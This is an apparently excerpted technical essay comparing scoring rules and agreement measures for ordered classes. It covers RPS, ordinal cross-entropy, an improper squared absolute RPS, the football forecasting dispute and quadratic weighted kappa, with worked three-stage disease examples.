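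A different kind of weighting, which counts each case in proportion to how rare its outcome is, rewards forecasts that differ from the true probabilities. The motive for it is that rare classes are often the important ones. But if a case with outcome k has weight c_k, the expected score is the same, up to a constant factor, as it would be if the true probabilities were proportional to q_k × c_k, so those become the best probabilities to report. With weights of one over the class frequency, the best report for group A is (0.556, 0.333, 0.111) instead of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The argument applies to any strictly proper rule, including NLL, so Kook and colleagues are mistaken when they offer an NLL with such weights as an example of a strictly proper rule.

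Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009), in *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation*, construct families of strictly proper scoring rules that are sensitive to distance and evaluate forecasts relative to a baseline the evaluator chooses. For disease stages, the overall class frequencies would be a natural baseline.

### Missing a rare class at the end of the scale

The near-zero forecaster's NLL was far worse than the truthful forecaster's, but its expected RPS is only slightly worse, at 0.176 against 0.170. For a group A patient who turns out to be in stage 3, the near-zero forecaster's RPS is 0.65 and the truthful forecaster's is 0.53.

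More generally, suppose a class at the end of the scale has true probability q, and a forecaster moves all of q to the neighbouring class but gets everything else right. The forecast then has an error of q at one cut and none at the others, so the excess RPS is q²/(K − 1). With three classes, this is 0.005 for a class that occurs in 10% of cases and 0.00005 for one that occurs in 1%. No feasible test set would be large enough to detect a difference of 0.00005. Adding more classes makes the excess even smaller.

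Suppose a doctor orders a follow-up whenever the forecast probability of stage 3, P, is above a threshold t. An unnecessary follow-up gives a loss of t and a missed case a loss of 1 − t, so a low threshold suits a doctor who considers missed cases much worse than unnecessary follow-ups. Suppose also that different doctors have different thresholds, spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the patient is at stage 3, the doctors with thresholds above P miss the case, and the average loss over all the doctors is (1 − P)²/2. If the patient is not at stage 3, the doctors with thresholds below P order unnecessary follow-ups, and the average loss is P²/2. In both cases this is half the squared error, so RPS is twice the average loss across all cuts and all thresholds.

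When a forecast replaces a true probability of 0.1 with 0.0001, only doctors with thresholds between the two values decide differently. They are about a tenth of all doctors, so the harm averaged over all doctors is small. But a clinic whose threshold is 0.02 makes the wrong decision for every patient in group A. RPS is a reasonable summary if the forecasts will serve people with very different thresholds, or if nobody knows the thresholds, but a poor one if everyone who uses the forecasts cares about small risks.

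### Log loss at every cut

Scoring each cut with log loss instead of squared error gives the *ordinal cross-entropy*. The penalty at each cut is −ln P_k if the outcome is class k or lower and −ln(1 − P_k) if it is higher, and the score is the average penalty over the K − 1 cuts. In terms of the doctors, log loss also adds up losses over all thresholds, but it gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), so very low and very high thresholds count for much more.

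The proofs that RPS is strictly proper and sensitive to distance carry over with small changes. The excess score is now the average, over the cuts, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a yes-or-no event with probability Q_k and one with probability P_k. This average is 0 only if Q_k = P_k at every cut, so the rule is strictly proper. Moving probability towards the outcome lowers at least one of the logarithmic penalties and raises none, so the rule is sensitive to distance. For the forecasts (1/4, 3/4, 0) and (1/4, 0, 3/4) with outcome 1, the scores are 0.693 and 1.386, so the second is again twice the first.

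Ordinal cross-entropy differs from RPS in how it treats the rare class. Its expected value is 0.509 for the truthful forecaster, 0.611 for the base-rate forecaster and 0.810 for the near-zero forecaster. Under RPS, the near-zero forecaster was well ahead of the base-rate one, with a score of 0.176 against 0.210. So RPS treats the near-zero forecaster mildly because it uses squared error, and its use of cumulative probabilities has little to do with it.

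Ordinal cross-entropy can still be infinite, but less often than NLL. It is infinite when a forecast gives zero probability to the outcome and to every class on one side of it. If the forecast is (0.5, 0, 0.5) and the outcome is class 2, for example, NLL is infinite but ordinal cross-entropy is 0.693.

Machine learning researchers reached the same loss by a different route, which Kook and colleagues trace to Frank and Hall, who in 2001 replaced one problem with K ordered classes by K − 1 yes-or-no problems. In 2008, Cheng and colleagues trained a neural network on a cumulative coding of the classes with either log loss or squared error, which are in effect ordinal cross-entropy and RPS, respectively. If the network predicts each cut separately, it can give "stage 1" a higher probability than "stage 1 or 2", which would make the probability of stage 2 negative. Cao and colleagues published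 a method in 2019 that prevents this. Models that predict a single distribution over the classes, such as the proportional odds model, don't have the problem. Meteorologists also have a version of the loss, a ranked form of the ignorance score that Tödter and Ahrens described in 2012.

### The preference for symmetric forecasts

Galdran makes two complaints about RPS. First, its penalty for a hard grade grows in proportion to the distance, while measures of medical grading usually square the distance. With three classes, missing by one class scores 0.5 and missing by two scores 1. Second, RPS has what Galdran calls a "hidden preference for symmetric predictions".

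Suppose the outcome is the middle of three classes. The forecast (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) scores (0.09 + 0.09)/2 = 0.09. The forecast (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) scores (0.2025 + 0.0025)/2 = 0.1025, which is worse, although it gave the outcome more probability. In the formula with random draws, the second forecast has a smaller average distance from the outcome, 0.5 against 0.6, but the formula also subtracts less for its spread, 0.295 against 0.42.

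It is a real feature of the score, and whether it counts as a fault depends on what we expect a single case to show. At the two cuts, the symmetric forecast has errors of 0.30 and 0.30, and the lopsided one has errors of 0.45 and 0.05. Squaring penalizes one large error more than two moderate ones. Neither forecast is more distant than the other in the formal sense, so a distance-sensitive rule may rank them either way. Ordinal cross-entropy ranks the lopsided forecast ahead, with 0.325 against 0.357. But it has a milder form of the same tendency, since (0.55, 0.45, 0) scores 0.399, worse than the symmetric forecast, despite giving the outcome more probability.

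Over many cases, the feature does not put an honest forecaster at a disadvantage. If the true probabilities are (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), the symmetric forecast's RPS is worse than the lopsided forecast's by 0.0425 on average. If the symmetric forecast is correct, the lopsided one is worse by the same amount.

### The squared absolute RPS

Galdran's remedy is the *squared absolute RPS*, which averages the absolute errors at the cuts, instead of the squared ones, and squares the result. Galdran's general formula and worked example differ by a constant factor, which can't affect a ranking on one scale. The numbers here follow the example. The symmetric forecast still scores 0.09, but the lopsided one now scores ((0.45 + 0.05)/2)² = 0.0625 and ranks better. With three classes, missing by one class now scores 0.25 and missing by two scores 1, as with squared distances.

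However, the new score is improper. Suppose the three classes are equally likely and the forecaster says so. If the outcome is at either end of the scale, the errors at the cuts are 2/3 and 1/3, so the score is 0.25. If it's in the middle, both errors are 1/3 and the score is 0.111. The expected score is (0.25 + 0.111 + 0.25)/3 = 0.204. A forecaster who claims to be certain of the middle class scores 0.25, 0 and 0.25 on the three outcomes, for an expected score of 0.167, which is better. Under RPS the honest forecast has the better expected score, 0.222 compared with 0.333.

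The reason is that the absolute errors at the cuts add up to the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The squared absolute RPS is the square of that distance, rescaled, and it lacks the RPS's credit for spread. The average distance from the forecast to the outcome is never smaller than the distance from the forecast's mean to the outcome, and the two are equal for every outcome only if all the probability is on one class or two neighbouring ones. The best report therefore has the true mean and puts all its probability on the class at that mean or on the two classes on either side of it.

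For group A the true mean is 1.6, and the best report is (0.4, 0.6, 0). Its expected score is 0.110, against 0.130 for the true probabilities. A model trained to minimise this score would learn to give patients in group A zero probability of being in stage 3. Galdran's tests on medical images couldn't have shown this, because they measured how well a score picked out cases with accurate hard grades.

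It is reasonable to want heavier penalties for distant errors, and a safer way to get them is to raise all the distances in the formula with random draws to a power. Gneiting and Raftery's work on energy scores shows that any exponent above 0 and below 2 gives a strictly proper rule. With an exponent of 1.5, a hard grade that misses by two classes is penalized 2.8 times as heavily as one that misses by one. At exactly 2, the formula reduces to the squared error of the forecast's mean, which is proper but gives the same score to any two forecasts with the same mean.

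### The football dispute

A long-running argument about RPS concerns football, where the outcomes are ordered home win, draw, away win. Constantinou and Fenton argued in 2012 that a score for football forecasts should be sensitive to distance. If the home team is one goal ahead, the away team needs one more goal to draw and two more to win. They made up five matches, each with a result and two competing forecasts, and argued that forecast α was better than forecast β in each. Of the scoring rules they tried, only RPS scored α better in all five. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (Wheatcroft, 2019) reproduces the matches and attributes the popularity of RPS in football research largely to their paper. The scores below are calculated from the forecasts.

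| Match (result) | Forecast α (home, draw, away) | Forecast β (home, draw, away) | RPS of α and β | NLL of α and β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (home) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0, 0.005 | 0, 0.105 |
| 2 (home) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.025, 0.156 | 0.223, 0.693 |
| 3 (draw) | (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.123, 0.185 | 1.204, 1.204 |
| 4 (home) | (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) | (0.6, 0.15, 0.25) | 0.091, 0.111 | 0.511, 0.511 |
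| 5 (home) | (0.57, 0.33, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.097, 0.100 | 0.562, 0.511 |

Match 4 is a clear case for sensitivity to distance, since β is more distant from a home win by the formal definition. Match 3 is not a clear case, because Constantinou and Fenton favour α on the grounds that its even split between the two teams is "more indicative of a draw". Galdran regards this preference for symmetry as a defect.

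Constantinou and Fenton acknowledge that match 5 is the most contentious, because β gave the home win more probability. They argue that α is the better guide for a gambler who wants to bet against an away win, since it gives the other two results a combined probability of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for β. Wheatcroft replies that such a gambler should score the yes-or-no forecasts for that bet separately, because a forecaster may be good at judging the chance of an away win and bad at telling home wins from draws. The result for match 5 is also sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. If α moved 0.03 from the draw to the away win, its RPS would be 0.101 and β would score better.

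Wheatcroft's main objection is to judging forecasts by a single result. In match 1, α was certain of a home win and the home side won, but β was the better forecast if the true probabilities were (0.9, 0.1, 0). Over many such matches, α would eventually give probability 0 to a draw that occurred. We can't tell which forecast is better without knowing the true probabilities. This seems right, and it applies equally to using single cases to criticise RPS, as Galdran does.

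Wheatcroft also compared the scores in two simulations where the true probabilities are known. The first used the five pairs of forecasts. For each match in a series, the computer chose α or β at random as the true distribution and drew a result from it. A perfect forecaster always reported the true distribution, and an imperfect one always reported the other. Wheatcroft counted how often each scoring rule gave the perfect forecaster the better average score. The log score did best for almost every length of series in match 5 and had a clear advantage in longer series in match 1. In match 4, the log score and the Brier score did about equally well, and RPS was well behind.

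The second simulation used bookmakers' odds for 39,343 real matches, according to the paper's text, although the league totals in the appendix add up to 32,820. Wheatcroft turned the odds into probabilities by taking one over the odds for each result and rescaling to remove the bookmaker's margin. Each simulated match used one of these distributions as the truth and a similar one as the imperfect forecast. When the two were very close, within an average of 0.01 or 0.025 per result, the log score identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then RPS. When they were further apart, the Brier score and RPS did about equally well, and the log score usually still did better than both. Wheatcroft recommended the log score for football and kept this conclusion in the version a journal accepted in 2021.

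In these simulations, the log score was almost certain to do at least as well as any other score. Suppose a judge has two forecasters' reports and the results, and knows that one forecaster is perfect, with each equally likely to be that one. The judge is most likely to be right by choosing the forecaster who gave the results the higher probability, which is the one with the lower total NLL. No other way of choosing can be right more often, whether or not it is proper, local or sensitive to distance. The first simulation fits this description exactly, and the second differs only slightly, in how it picks the imperfect forecast.

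Ties probably explain the exception that Wheatcroft reports for match 3 in very short series. Both forecasts give a draw a probability of 0.3, so their log scores are equal after a single drawn match. If a tie counts as a failure, the log score identifies the perfect forecaster in 47.5% of one-match series and RPS does so in 62.5%. If a coin toss settles ties, both figures are 62.5%.

Match 4 shows how RPS uses evidence inefficiently in this setting. Both forecasts give a home win a probability of 0.6, so a home win is no evidence about which is true. The log score and the Brier score are therefore equal for the two forecasts after a home win. RPS always gives α a better score, whichever forecast is true. This effect evens out over many matches, but it adds noise. By a normal approximation, RPS needs about 1.6 times as many matches as the log score to pick the perfect forecaster equally often.

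The simulations measure how quickly a score identifies the correct candidate when one is exactly right. A statistician choosing between two fully specified models, one of which is correct, should use the likelihood. But in practice no football model is exactly right, so this argument for the likelihood no longer applies. With more data, NLL more reliably favours the forecaster with the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, and RPS more reliably favours the one whose cumulative probabilities are closer to the true ones. These can be different forecasters. For example, the near-zero and base-rate forecasters are both wrong, and the two scores rank them in opposite orders however many patients there are.

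Wheatcroft acknowledges this limit, calls the choice between imperfect forecasters subjective, and leaves to future work which kinds of error each score favours. Constantinou and Fenton's gambler is a reasonable place to start on that question. Someone who bets only against away wins needs accurate probabilities at one cut and loses nothing if the forecaster confuses home wins with draws.

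## Quadratic weighted kappa

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures how well two sets of hard grades agree. One set may be the true classes and the other a model's predictions, or both may come from human raters. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, in 1960. In 1968 he added weights so that some disagreements could count more than others. Squared distances became the usual weights for ordered scales after a 1973 paper by Fleiss and Cohen. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (Vaughn and Justice, 2015) lists three machine learning contests on Kaggle that ranked entries by QWK, two on scoring students' essays and short answers and one on grading diabetic eye disease.

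### From a table of grades to a coefficient

Suppose the truthful forecaster grades each patient with their most probable stage. Everyone in group A then gets grade 1 and everyone in group B gets grade 3. The table counts the 200 patients by true stage and grade. The numbers in brackets are the counts expected if the grades were independent of the true stages. Each expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by 200.

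| True stage | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 (30) | 0 (0) | 10 (30) | 60 |
| 2 | 40 (40) | 0 (0) | 40 (40) | 80 |
| 3 | 10 (30) | 0 (0) | 50 (30) | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

The weight of a cell is the squared distance between the true stage and the grade, so a miss by one stage counts 1 and a miss by two counts 4. The observed disagreement is 40 × 1 + 10 × 4 = 80 in each group, or 160 altogether. The bracketed counts give an expected disagreement of 30 × 4 + 40 × 1 + 40 × 1 + 30 × 4 = 320. Then

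QWK = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement) = 1 − 160/320 = 0.5.

Many published formulas divide every weight by (K − 1)², but this factor cancels.

A QWK of 1 means that all the grades match, 0 means that they disagree as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they disagree more than that. Rapallo (2020), in *Analysis of the Weighted Kappa and Its Maximum with Markov Moves*, points out that QWK cannot reach 1 unless each grade appears as often in one set as in the other. Here the forecaster never gives grade 2, although 80 patients are in stage 2. Even if the forecaster's 100 grades of 1 and 100 grades of 3 were assigned to patients in the best possible way, the disagreement would be 80 and QWK would be 0.75.

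### The moment form

The table isn't needed to compute QWK. Let y be the true grade and g the predicted grade, with means μ_y and μ_g. The observed disagreement, divided by the number of cases, is the average of (y − g)², or the mean squared error of the grades. It equals

Var(y) + Var(g) + (μ_y − μ_g)² − 2 Cov(y, g).

The expected disagreement is the same average when we pair each true grade with every predicted grade in the set, instead of only its own. This pairing breaks any link between the two, so the covariance term disappears and the other three stay. Subtracting the ratio from 1 gives

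QWK = 2 Cov(y, g) / [Var(y) + Var(g) + (μ_y − μ_g)²].

In the example, both means are 2, the true stages have a variance of 0.6, the grades have a variance of 1 and the covariance is 0.4. QWK is therefore 0.8/1.6 = 0.5, as before. These variances use a divisor of n. *Corrected Zegers-ten Berge Coefficients Are Special Cases of Cohen's Weighted Kappa* (Warrens, 2014) gives Schuster's version for the more usual variances, which use n − 1. In that version, the squared difference of means is multiplied by n/(n − 1).

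In 1989 Lin proposed the same formula as the *concordance correlation coefficient*, a measure of agreement between two continuous measurements. It splits into two factors, which *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (2026), a review, describes as precision and accuracy:

QWK = r × 2 / (v + 1/v + u²).

Here r is the Pearson correlation, v is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and u is the difference between the means divided by the square root of the product of the standard deviations. The second factor is 1 when the means and spreads match and smaller otherwise. For the truthful forecaster's grades, r is 0.516. The second factor is 0.968 because the grades are more spread out than the true stages.

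The second factor separates agreement from correlation. If a hospital recorded every stage one grade too high, as 2, 3 and 4, its records would have a correlation of 1 with the true stages but a QWK of 0.55. QWK is never further from 0 than the correlation, and Cohen noted in 1968 that the two are equal when each grade appears as often in one set as in the other.

Fleiss and Cohen defended the squared weights by showing that, with many cases, QWK is an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in grades that comes from real differences between cases. For example, if two raters each report the true value plus independent noise, and the noise makes up a quarter of the variance of their grades, QWK is 0.75. Warrens observes that quadratic weights became the standard solely because of this argument, and that the argument fits some other versions of weighted kappa better.

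### Decision rules

QWK needs a set of cases and uses only hard grades, so it isn't a scoring rule for forecasts. For a single patient with a wrong grade, the observed and expected disagreement are equal, so QWK is 0 however large the error. If the grade is right, both are 0 and QWK is undefined. QWK is also undefined for a larger set if all the true classes and grades are the same.

To evaluate a forecaster with QWK, we first have to choose a decision rule. The table applies two rules to the five forecasters.

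| Forecaster | Most probable class, groups A and B | QWK | Rounded mean, groups A and B | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 |
| Swapped | 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| Near-zero | 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 |
| Base-rate | 2 and 2 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 0 |

If each forecaster predicts its most probable class, the truthful forecaster gets the same QWK as three forecasters whose probabilities are wrong in quite different ways. If each predicts its rounded mean instead, the truthful forecaster scores lower than two of them. Its means are 1.6 and 2.4, which both round to 2, so it gives everyone in the set the same grade. Its QWK is then 0, because a constant has no covariance with the true grades. The overconfident forecaster's means are 1.12 and 2.88, which round to 1 and 3.

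The truthful forecaster's rounded means have a mean squared error of 0.6, compared with 0.8 for grades 1 and 3. Rounding the mean always gives the hard grade with the smallest expected squared error. Grades 1 and 3 nevertheless have the better QWK.

The best grade for a patient can also depend on the other patients. Suppose half the patients at a second clinic come from group A and the other half are certain to be in stage 1. Giving grade 1 to the certain cases and grade 2 to group A yields a QWK of 0.5. Giving group A grade 1 as well yields 0, because everyone has the same grade. In the original population, if group B gets grade 3, group A should get grade 1, because grade 2 yields a QWK of only 0.36. Group A patients have the same probabilities in both places, so no rule that uses only a patient's own forecast can always give the grade that is best for QWK.

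### The prediction that maximises QWK

If a grader may use decimals, there is an exact answer to what the best predictions are. Let σ be the standard deviation of the labels (the true grades) and s the standard deviation of the predictions. A difference in means only makes the denominator larger, so the best predictions have the same mean as the labels. Then

QWK = r × 2σs / (σ² + s²).

The fraction equals 1 when s = σ and is smaller otherwise, because σ² + s² exceeds 2σs by (σ − s)². For any given correlation, QWK is therefore highest when the predictions have the same spread as the labels, and it then equals the correlation.

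The remaining step is to find the predictions with the highest correlation. Let m be the *conditional mean*, the average true grade among cases that look the same to the predictor. What is left of a label after subtracting m is unpredictable from the available information, so the covariance of any prediction with the labels equals its covariance with m. The correlation is therefore highest when the prediction is a rising straight-line function of m. If r now stands for the correlation between m and the labels, the standard deviation of m is rσ. Dividing by r restores the full spread:

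best prediction = μ + (m − μ) / r,

where μ is the mean of the labels.

Kim, Luta and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Agreement Linear Prediction via the Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, credit the general result to Bottai and colleagues and add, citing Christensen, that this predictor also has the smallest squared error among predictors whose mean and variance match those of the labels. Vaughn and Justice reached the same formula for linear models. The linear model with the highest QWK is the ordinary least-squares fit with its deviations from the mean divided by the highest attainable kappa.

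If the conditional mean has a correlation of 0.5 with the labels, the stretching doubles every deviation from the mean.

| Prediction | Standard deviation, relative to the labels | Mean squared error, relative to the label variance | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall mean for every case | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The conditional mean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| The conditional mean, stretched | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

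The stretched predictions have the best QWK, but their squared error is no lower than that of a constant guess. In general, their squared error is 2(1 − r) times the label variance, where r is the correlation between predictions and labels, so it is higher than that of the constant guess when r is below 0.5.

In the three-stage example, the conditional means of 1.6 and 2.4 have a QWK of 0.42, and stretching them to 1.23 and 2.77 raises it to 0.52. The stretched values round to 1 and 3, as do the overconfident forecaster's means. Overconfidence also moves the means away from the centre, so it can improve QWK while making the probabilities worse.

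Predictions with the same squared error can also have different QWKs. *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square* (2019) derives the largest and smallest coefficient that a given error allows. For example, if the squared error is a quarter of the label variance, predictions that halve every label's deviation from the mean have a QWK of 0.80, while predictions that enlarge every deviation by half have a QWK of 0.92. The more spread-out predictions score higher because their spread increases the denominator of the ratio in QWK, while the numerator, the squared error, stays the same.

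Nedel'ko (2018), in *On the Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, concludes that QWK is a doubtful criterion for most prediction problems, because the stretching distorts the forecast without improving its statistical properties. This criticism is right when people use each prediction on its own. For example, a doctor who wants the likely severity of one patient's disease should get the conditional mean or, better, the whole forecast.

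Sometimes the spread itself matters. Kim and colleagues describe a formula for converting readings from an older type of eye scanner to those of a newer type, which its developers chose to maximise Lin's coefficient. Least-squares conversions would contain too few very high and very low readings, so a clinic that mixed converted and new readings would misjudge how common extreme values are. An exam board that wants a machine to award as many top marks as its human examiners has a similar reason to care about spread. *A simple squared-error reformulation for ordinal classification* (2016) is among the machine learning papers that have tried training models directly on QWK, which encourages more spread-out predictions.

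### The mix of cases

The truthful forecaster's QWK is 0.5 over the whole population. Within group A or group B alone it is 0, because the forecaster gives every patient in a group the same grade. A population's QWK is therefore not always the average of its groups' values. NLL and RPS are averages over cases, so a population's score is always the average of its groups' scores, weighted by size.

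Adding easy cases can greatly raise QWK. Suppose the clinic also sees 100 patients who are obviously in stage 1 and 100 who are obviously in stage 3, and the forecaster grades all of them correctly. The grades for the first 200 patients are unchanged, so the total disagreement stays at 160, but the expected disagreement rises from 320 to 720, and QWK rises from 0.50 to 0.78.

This difference is large enough to change a decision. In *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena cite a widely used criterion from Williamson and colleagues that an essay-scoring system should have a QWK of at least 0.70 against human scores. By that standard, the forecaster would fail on the original patients and pass on the larger set.

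The intraclass correlation helps to explain this behaviour because it is a share of variance, which depends on how much the cases vary. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, distinguish *agreement*, which is how close two assessments are, from *reliability*, which is how well an assessment distinguishes between the patients in a particular population. The same measurement error lowers reliability more when the patients are alike. They consider yes-or-no assessments and note that kappa can be close to 0 even when two raters agree on 85% of cases. QWK combines the two ideas, since its numerator measures agreement and its denominator depends on the population.

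Ratings of AI-generated text often vary little. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting the reasoning from legal judgments, reports QWK for several qualities rated on a fixed scale. QWK was 0.74 for legal language, where the ratings varied. For qualities where almost all the ratings were the same, small fluctuations could move QWK over a wide range and even below zero.

QWKs from different test sets are therefore comparable only if the labels have a similar spread. Comparing two models on the same test set is safer because the labels are the same, although the spread of each model's predictions still affects the denominator of its QWK.

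### Agreement on the middle grade

Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, proved that correct grades in the middle of a scale may not affect QWK. QWK doesn't depend on how many cases both raters put in the middle grade if the number of grades is odd and at least one of the two raters uses the grades symmetrically, giving the lowest grade as often as the highest, the second lowest as often as the second highest, and so on.

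One of his examples has three grades. Both raters give grade 2 to c of the cases.

| | Rater 2: grade 1 | Rater 2: grade 2 | Rater 2: grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: grade 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Rater 1: grade 2 | 4 | c | 1 |
| Rater 1: grade 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Rater 1 gives 12 cases grade 1 and 12 cases grade 3, so the theorem applies for any value of c. In the results below, *linear weighted kappa* weights each cell by the absolute difference between its two grades.

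| c | Number of cases | Exact agreement | Linear weighted kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 45% | 0.344 | 0.500 |
| 21 | 50 | 68% | 0.477 | 0.500 |
| 71 | 100 | 84% | 0.541 | 0.500 |

To prove this, we measure the grades from the middle one, so that they become −1, 0 and 1. If the two raters' grades were unrelated, the expected total disagreement would be the sum of rater 1's squared grades plus the sum of rater 2's squared grades, minus a term proportional to the product of their means. If one rater's grades are symmetric about the middle, their mean is 0 and the last term vanishes. A case that both raters put in the middle adds 0 to both sums and to the observed disagreement. In the example, the observed disagreement is 22 and the two sums are 24 and 20, so QWK is 1 − 22/44 for every c. The proof requires only that one rater's mean is the middle grade, so exact symmetry isn't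 necessary.

Near-symmetry is common because many grade distributions peak in the middle. In the disease example, the distribution of true stages is symmetric. If 800 more patients were all in stage 2 and the forecaster graded them all correctly, the share of exactly correct grades would rise from 50% to 90%, but QWK would stay at 0.5. The easy patients in stages 1 and 3 had such a large effect because each correct grade at distance d from the middle adds 2d² to the expected disagreement and nothing to the observed disagreement.

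Warrens's second theorem gives conditions under which QWK is exactly 0. On a three-point scale, this happens if, for example, one rater's grade 1 cases and grade 3 cases get the same number of each grade from the other rater. In one of his tables, two raters grade 30 cases on such a scale and agree on 20 of them. Rater 2 gives grade 2 to 18 cases, and rater 1 agrees on 17 of these. Rater 2 gives grade 1 to six cases, of which rater 1 grades one as 1, three as 2 and two as 3. Rater 1 splits the six cases that rater 2 grades 3 in the same way. Linear weighted kappa is 0.198 and QWK is 0.

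The two raters' grades are clearly related, since rater 2's middle grades are very informative. But rater 2's extreme grades don't indicate whether a case is low or high, and QWK depends on that distinction. *Functional Correlations in the Pursuit of Performance Assessment of Classifiers* (2019) notes more generally that weighted kappa is closely related to the Pearson correlation, so a value of 0 doesn't establish that two sets of grades are independent.

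Warrens concluded that anyone who wants a single index of agreement on an ordered scale should report linear weighted kappa instead of QWK. The results show that QWK poorly summarizes how often two raters agree. They are a weaker objection to QWK if the purpose is to check whether grades separate low cases from high ones, because extra cases in the middle provide little evidence about that.

### The spacing and number of grades

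Like RPS, QWK treats the grades as evenly spaced, and Doewes and colleagues show how much this can affect the score. One rater gives three essays the grades 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 2, 1 and 3. QWK is 0.50. If the top grade is called 4 instead of 3, QWK rises to 0.79, although the raters still disagree about the same two essays.

Squaring the distances further assumes that one error of two grades is as bad as four errors of one grade. Rapallo notes that squared weights are not a mathematical distance, because the penalty for going from grade 1 to grade 3 directly is larger than the sum of the penalties for two single steps. Linear weights avoid this. The observed disagreement under linear weights is the mean absolute error of the grades, which is the RPS of hard grades multiplied by K − 1. Linear weighted kappa is also a weighted average of the ordinary kappas for the yes-or-no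 questions at the K − 1 cuts, so interpreting it requires no assumption about spacing. The truthful forecaster's most probable stages have a linear weighted kappa of 0.40.

QWK also depends on the number of grades. Suppose two raters judge essays on a continuous scale, and their judgements are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. If they report only whether an essay is in the better or worse half, their QWK is (2/π) × arcsin 0.8 = 0.59. As the scale becomes finer, QWK approaches 0.80 and the share of exact matches falls from 80% towards zero, although the underlying judgements stay the same. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, cite a 1996 study by Brenner and Kliebsch which found that QWK rises with the number of grades, particularly between two and five.

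Doewes and colleagues tested how the choice of training score affects QWK, using essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, the source of the Kaggle essay contest. Two people had scored each essay, and the researchers trained models on the higher of the two scores, their mean or their sum. With one of the algorithms, the QWK for the third essay topic was 0.675 for the mean and 0.702 for the sum, so the system reached 0.70 with the sum but not with the mean. The sum gave the highest QWK for all six topics and all three algorithms.

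The likely explanation is rounding, since a sum keeps the half-points that disappear when someone rounds a mean to a whole grade. Doubling every score can't be the reason by itself, because it multiplies both the observed and the expected disagreement by four. On the same topic, unweighted kappa, which counts every disagreement equally, moved in the opposite direction, from 0.515 to 0.324, and linear weighted kappa fell only from 0.589 to 0.543. The researchers suggest linear weights as the most stable choice, with a new acceptance threshold to match.

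### The dispute over chance correction

Other criticisms concern the correction for chance. Doewes and colleagues describe two raters who score 1,000 essays and give almost all of them a 9. The raters agree on 99.6% of the essays, but their QWK is only about 0.49. The researchers also took a model's table of grades for a topic scored from 0 to 3, on which its QWK was 0.765. Moving some of the agreements from one score to another, without changing their total number, lowered QWK to 0.599. Swapping two entries on the diagonal of the altered table then raised it to 0.855.

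In all these tables the changes affected only the disagreement expected by chance. When the agreed grades were more spread out, the expected disagreement was larger, and so was QWK. A low value is defensible for the 1,000 essays, although critics call such results a paradox. Only five essays received a grade other than 9 from at least one rater, and the raters differed on four of them. On this evidence, the raters do not reliably pick out the weaker essays. But the evidence consists of only five essays, which QWK does not show, so another sample could easily give a very different value.

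Yannakoudakis and Cummins argue that kappa is wrong for evaluating automated graders. Their examples have only two grades, pass and fail, so the weights make no difference. In one example, human graders pass 80 of 100 essays. The first system passes 20 of those 80 and none of the others, so it agrees with the human grades on 40 essays. The second passes 60 of the 80 and 15 of the others, so it agrees on 65. Kappa is 0.12 for the first system and 0 for the second, although the second agrees more often and its pass rate is closer to the human one.

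This example supports kappa more than it undermines it. The second system passes 75% of the good essays and 75% of the bad ones, so its decisions are unrelated to quality. The first system is much too strict but never passes a bad essay. A teacher who wanted the right pass rate would prefer the second system, but passing 75% of essays at random would do just as well.

To remedy this, Yannakoudakis and Cummins recommend Gwet's agreement coefficient with quadratic weights, which uses a more conservative estimate of chance agreement. They call the Brennan–Prediger coefficient a good alternative. It assumes that a guessing rater would pick every grade equally often. Both coefficients give odd results on the disease example.

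| Grades for groups A and B | QWK | Brennan–Prediger, quadratic weights | Gwet, quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

A grader who ignores the test and puts everyone in stage 2 does better on both coefficients than one who uses it. That ranking is reasonable if the aim is to keep errors small, since the constant grade has the lower squared error. But Yannakoudakis and Cummins themselves say in a footnote that a measure should penalise trivial systems that always assign the most common score. Their other main finding, that kappa values from different sets of essays aren't comparable, is hard to dispute because kappa depends on the mix of cases.

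### Reasons to use QWK

The best argument for QWK is that it works the same way for people and machines. An examiner assigns a grade, not a set of probabilities, so a single wrong grade would give the examiner an infinite NLL. With QWK, a researcher can compare two examiners with each other and then compare a model with one of them on the same essays. The formula is symmetric, so nobody has to decide which examiner is correct. It applies to only two sets of grades at a time, though, and Doewes and colleagues suggest averaging over pairs of raters when there are more than two.

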